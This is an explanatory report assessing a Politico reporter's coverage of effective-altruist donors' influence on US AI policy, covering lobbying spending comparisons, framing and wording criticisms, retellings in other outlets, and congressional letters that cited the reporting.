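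Lobbying figures leave out most of what such a group does, because research grants, open letters and advertising can all affect policy without counting as lobbying under federal law. The institute also didn't need to raise much money. InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, puts the institute's 2023 income at $624,714, of which one person gave $600,000. Buterin's gift covered the rest of the institute's costs.

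The institute no longer holds most of that money itself. It spent $17.4 million in 2024 and had total assets of $6.35 million, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which draws on tax filings.

The $665.8 million was also only the paper value of the donation. Buterin gave Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him an enormous quantity unasked. The figure was the number of coins multiplied by the market price, but selling that many coins drives the price down. In March 2026 Buterin said the institute had got about $500 million for the coins, a quarter less than the stated value.

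Buterin also said that he and the institute were no longer closely aligned. Open Philanthropy can decline to renew a grant if it comes to disagree with a group's work, but Buterin had no such leverage because he had made his whole donation at once, five years earlier.

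## Were the reports fair, and what followed from them?

Bordelon's critics rarely disputed the grants and placements he reported. They objected mostly to the framing, and the objection backed by the most figures was about lobbying money.

### What the industry spends

The Technoskeptic's *Once You See the Big Tech Bias You Can't Unsee It* was an angry reply to Bordelon's February 2024 report on lobbying by the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety. The magazine, which is critical of the technology industry, projected the two groups' quarterly spending to $800,000 a year and added about $150,000 for the Future of Life Institute, for a total just under $1 million. It compared this with $957 million, a CNBC figure for 2023 based on data from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. It accused Bordelon and his editors of either failing to look the number up or leaving it out because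 it would ruin their premise.

The $957 million is the total that organizations active on AI spent on federal lobbying on all subjects, not just AI. Lobbying disclosures give a quarterly total and a list of issues but don't divide the money among them, so a company that spent $5 million mostly on taxes and mentioned AI once counts for the full $5 million. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that OpenSecrets counted 460 organizations active on AI in 2023. They include the Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies on nearly everything that affects business.

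The Technoskeptic allowed for this by assuming that a fifth of the money went to AI. That gives $191 million, about 200 times what the safety groups spent. That share is a guess, and probably a high one. According to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, so the 2023 figure should be lower unless the two counts use different methods. Some of the money also came from companies that wanted rules. The magazine's list of firms opposed to regulation includes OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked Congress for licensing.

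But the magazine's basic point holds even with a much lower guess. If only 1 percent of the $957 million concerned AI, the industry still outspent the safety groups ten to one. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute thought that big tech outspent all of civil society, including academia, by five or ten to one, according to a 2024 press report that the forum user Espiritdescali reposted.

Bordelon's best defense is his other work, which shows that he wasn't ignoring the industry. He had covered company-funded Senate fellows less than three months before the February article, and *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* followed in May. Still, the February article needed a sentence comparing the two sides' budgets for people who read none of his other coverage.

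The comparison mattered because Bordelon began *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* by writing that critics saw the lobbying as "a well-funded smokescreen to head off regulation and competition". One of the two groups, the Center for AI Policy, later ran short of money. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, told supporters that traditional donors had turned it down and that it would have to close within 30 days unless others donated.

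The center's proposals don't look much like a smokescreen either. It wanted developer liability for severe harms, permits for high-risk systems, and a regulator that could pause projects in an emergency. Leading AI companies would have been among the first affected by all of these. The claim about competition is more plausible, since permits can burden small firms more than large ones.

### Who got a hearing

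Effective altruists who discussed the October 2023 report online thought Bordelon had held the movement's critics to a lower standard than its defenders. One singled out a quotation from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who summarized the movement's message as "It's going to take over the world, Terminator, blah blah blah".

The complaint looks weak on a simple count. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon quoted Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy about as often as Venkatasubramanian. He printed replies from Horizon, RAND and two other think tanks, and from Dustin Moskovitz, who promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. He also mentioned that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", a point against the argument that Anthropic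 wanted licensing to keep competitors out.

Bordelon also checked what the defenders told him. Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. He found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". He also reported a statement in their favor, that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

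The complaint is stronger about what the defenders were quoted on, since nearly all of them were answering accusations about money on behalf of an organization. Venkatasubramanian asked what the extinction claims were based on and how likely they were to come true, but Bordelon quoted no independent researcher who took the risk seriously and could answer. Such people weren't hard to find, since hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the statement on extinction risk that May.

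Bordelon treated Levine's argument about licensing similarly. Levine said that rules for the most advanced models would fall hardest on the rich companies that build them. Bordelon responded that "many AI experts" disputed this, but at that point named only Venkatasubramanian. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had made a related argument earlier in the article. Both may be right, but citing two experts doesn't show that many disputed Levine's claim.

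Bordelon handled the question of evidence better that December in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, his article on the culture clash. In it, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy answered directly that data on catastrophes is scarce because they haven't happened yet, and that people had called the organization's pandemic work speculative until COVID-19 arrived. Samuel Hammond, who sympathized with the movement, said those who called existential risk a distraction were "full of it".

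The skeptics in the December article are harder to assess because several were anonymous. They said they feared losing money from funders linked to effective altruism, which is a good reason to withhold a name. But their anonymity also means readers can't tell whether these researchers had lost grants to the people they were criticizing.

Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said on the record that superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to emphasize catastrophic threats to win Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats began long before its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016, and was not directed toward existential threats. Bordelon printed both accounts and had no document that could settle the matter.

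Some effective altruists thought the reporting had a point. One commenter thought it perfectly reasonable to mention the investments, board seats and marriage that linked Open Philanthropy with AI companies, but guessed that Horizon would look fairly ordinary beside other foundations and companies that court Congress. Another called Open Philanthropy's influence in Congress a fact and urged the movement to explain itself better to outsiders. The person who catalogued Bordelon's articles had also read several of his reports on other lobbies and thought he was no harder on effective altruism than on them.

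### The wording

The objection to Bordelon's language is strongest for the December article. In his own narration, he called the movement's members "prophets of the AI apocalypse" and compared their fervor to that of religious converts. He attributed the word "cult" to some observers and to Connell. That attribution would normally be important, but it matters somewhat less here because the narration around the quotation is also full of religious imagery.

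Similarly, an anonymous biosecurity researcher used the word "infiltration" for the movement's arrival in Washington. Later in the article Bordelon wrote, without quotation marks, that most observers were surprised at how thoroughly effective altruists had "infiltrated key policy nodes". Most of the effective altruists had applied for openly advertised fellowships and jobs, so a neutral verb would have been more accurate.

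Bordelon also reported that some of the newcomers lived in group houses, had polyamorous relationships or went by three initials. These details have little to do with whether a donor is influencing legislation, but they make the movement seem odd, and readers may find it easier to dismiss an odd group's argument without considering it.

The October article was more restrained. "AI apocalypse" appears in the summary under the headline, and editors often write both. They may well have chosen "took over Washington" too, which is a strong claim about a little more than a dozen fellows. But in the text, Bordelon referred to the network's "fixation on speculative harms", a phrase that favors the critics' view of how real the harms are.

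Editors were not solely to blame for the overstatement. Bordelon wrote in December that effective altruists were "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI, but the evidence supports only calling them influential. In the same article, the economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, said he had heard that they were having trouble getting through to people in Washington. Representative Ted Lieu was noncommittal just after an advocate from the Future of Life Institute pressed him to restrict open-source models.

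### Bordelon's own view of the risk

Bordelon came closest to stating his own view in an interview with a colleague, Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. He said that effective altruists were raising real questions and that even their critics thought most of them were sincere. But he said there was "just not enough evidence" yet to support some of the fears about the most advanced systems.

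That was a judgment about the evidence in December 2023, and only about some of the fears. Bordelon has not publicly estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe or said that the risk is imaginary. He told Schreckinger that one easy explanation for the focus on catastrophe was that the industry wanted to distract people from privacy, bias and copyright. But when Schreckinger asked whether the influence campaign was altruism or ordinary lobbying, he said he didn't think it was "an either/or".

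Bordelon was more definite about the effect of the money. He said Open Philanthropy often asked little of grantees beyond working on a given subject, and that its grants were hard to refuse. In his account, this discouraged skeptics from speaking publicly and led think tanks to repeat one another. His view of the cult comparison was milder than his article that month might suggest. Schreckinger jokingly asked whether effective altruists were more likely to hold secret midnight rites or to exchange messages with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI will kill everyone, about thought experiments. Bordelon replied that it was "obviously the latter."

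### Retellings in the press

Other journalists covered the October report within days. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* pointed readers to Politico's coverage of groups linked to effective altruism in the United States and Britain. Lazzaro summarized the article at length in Fortune and treated it as a warning about how easily special interests can influence the government.

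Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence across Washington, a word Bordelon had not used. Bordelon's article came closest to it in two quotations. Venkatasubramanian said the conflicts of interest were "all kind of hidden", and David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask where the money came from. "Little noticed" would have been fairer than "covertly", since Horizon listed the fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy published the grants.

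Lazzaro also attributed the fellowships to "Silicon Valley forces" and then discussed commercial motives. Bordelon had written that the funder had ties to AI companies, and had quoted its denial that money was the motive. Lazzaro's retelling made the funder hard to tell apart from the industry. But Lazzaro did include the big companies' lobbying budgets, the kind of context The Technoskeptic later wanted from Bordelon.

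### The House committee's warning about AI safety grants

On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI Safety Institute and planned to pay outside groups for research. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) reports that the lawmakers complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from expert criticism. They asked NIST to award the money openly and on scientific merit.

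Bordelon covered the letter in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. He identified the think tank as RAND through two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company. The lawmakers hadn't named RAND as a recipient, but they did cite a RAND report on biosecurity as an example of work without academic peer review, which fits what the sources told him. A committee spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved, and NIST said it had made no decisions.

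The dates make it doubtful that Bordelon's reporting prompted the letter. His article on RAND's part in the executive order appeared on December 15 at the earliest, a day after the lawmakers wrote. His October article had mentioned Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, so committee staff could have known about them from Politico. But the spokesperson said the staff's concerns began on November 2, when NIST told them it meant to fund two outside groups without a competition, and grew when officials left the plan out of a public session on November 17 and a briefing on December 11.

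The lawmakers said they were concerned about competition and research quality. The same two anonymous sources claimed that the lawmakers were also worried about Open Philanthropy. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, was praising the lawmakers rather than Bordelon's reporting when she told him that the letter suggested Congress was beginning to see "how much measurement matters".

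### Ted Cruz's letters

Senator Ted Cruz, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used the reporting and cited it in footnotes. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* announced that he had written to the Commerce and Transportation departments, the FTC and the National Science Foundation in July 2024. He asked whether they had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in staff paid from outside the government to carry out President Biden's AI order.

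Cruz had good reason to request the records. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the Government Accountability Office had warned Congress two years earlier that the government did not know how often agencies used the act. Because Cruz was in the minority, he could not compel agencies to produce the records. Republicans won the Senate that November, and Cruz became chairman in January 2025, the same month President Trump revoked the order.

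Cruz cited Bordelon's October article in the letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), for the statement that critics had raised "reasonable concerns" about fellows serving their funders. He cited the New York Post for the more specific claim that Moskovitz was paying people in AI roles at the Commerce Department and elsewhere. Bordelon had not listed any of the four agencies among the fellows' employers. He had listed the Senate Commerce Committee itself, which had since hired its fellow full-time, but he did not say which party's staff the fellow had joined.

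Cruz and the critics he relied on wanted nearly opposite things. He adopted their suspicion of the donors but left out the regulation they were asking for. Venkatasubramanian had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which calls for protection against algorithmic discrimination, and he feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from that problem. In the same letter, Cruz called "algorithmic discrimination" an "alarmist phrase" meant to justify policing and possibly censoring algorithms.

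In September, Cruz cited two of Bordelon's articles in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. The article on RAND and the executive order supported what Cruz said about RAND's written drafts. He cited the other, the February lobbying report, for his description of Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI.

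Cruz's claim differed from Bordelon's February report, which listed Open Philanthropy among organizations "with close ties to the AI industry" and said that Moskovitz financed it. A company's charitable arm gives away the company's money, but Open Philanthropy gave away the money of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and OpenAI was one of its grant recipients. The conflict of interest deserved scrutiny, but Cruz was wrong to present it as corporate control.

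Cruz spent much of the letter on a separate accusation, that RAND had helped the Biden administration censor social media. He relied on RAND publications, federal contracts and other news outlets. He asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order and invited whistleblowers to contact his office.

### Later attention to the same donors

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by Moskovitz and other effective altruists. Sacks credited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media covers technology, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). That article does not connect the claim to Bordelon.

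Sacks also went much further than Bordelon, who wrote about money reaching policy staff. Sacks argued that the money had changed American public opinion. His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, while these donors are known for funding work on other risks.

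The Washington Examiner also investigated the donors in 2025. Its article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* was about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which uses money from Open Philanthropy and similar funders to pay the salaries of reporters at outlets including Bloomberg and NBC News. The center said that neither it nor its donors had any control over what the fellows wrote. The newspaper asked much the same question about newsrooms that Bordelon had asked about Congress, but it did not mention his work, and the similarity doesn't prove that it drew on his reporting.

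In its 2025 article on Horizon, the Washington Examiner reproduced Tim Stretton's remark about the AI industry placing staff in Congress exactly as Bordelon had printed it in October 2023, including the words Politico had inserted in square brackets. It also quoted Bordelon's description of Matheny as a "luminary in the effective altruist community". The article did not name Politico as the source of either quotation.

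The Washington Examiner's April 2026 article on the Biden White House relied less directly on Bordelon's reporting. Its main evidence was new and came from documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. But the newspaper also quoted Cruz's line about "reasonable concerns" that fellows were serving their funders, and Cruz's only source for that statement was Bordelon's October article.
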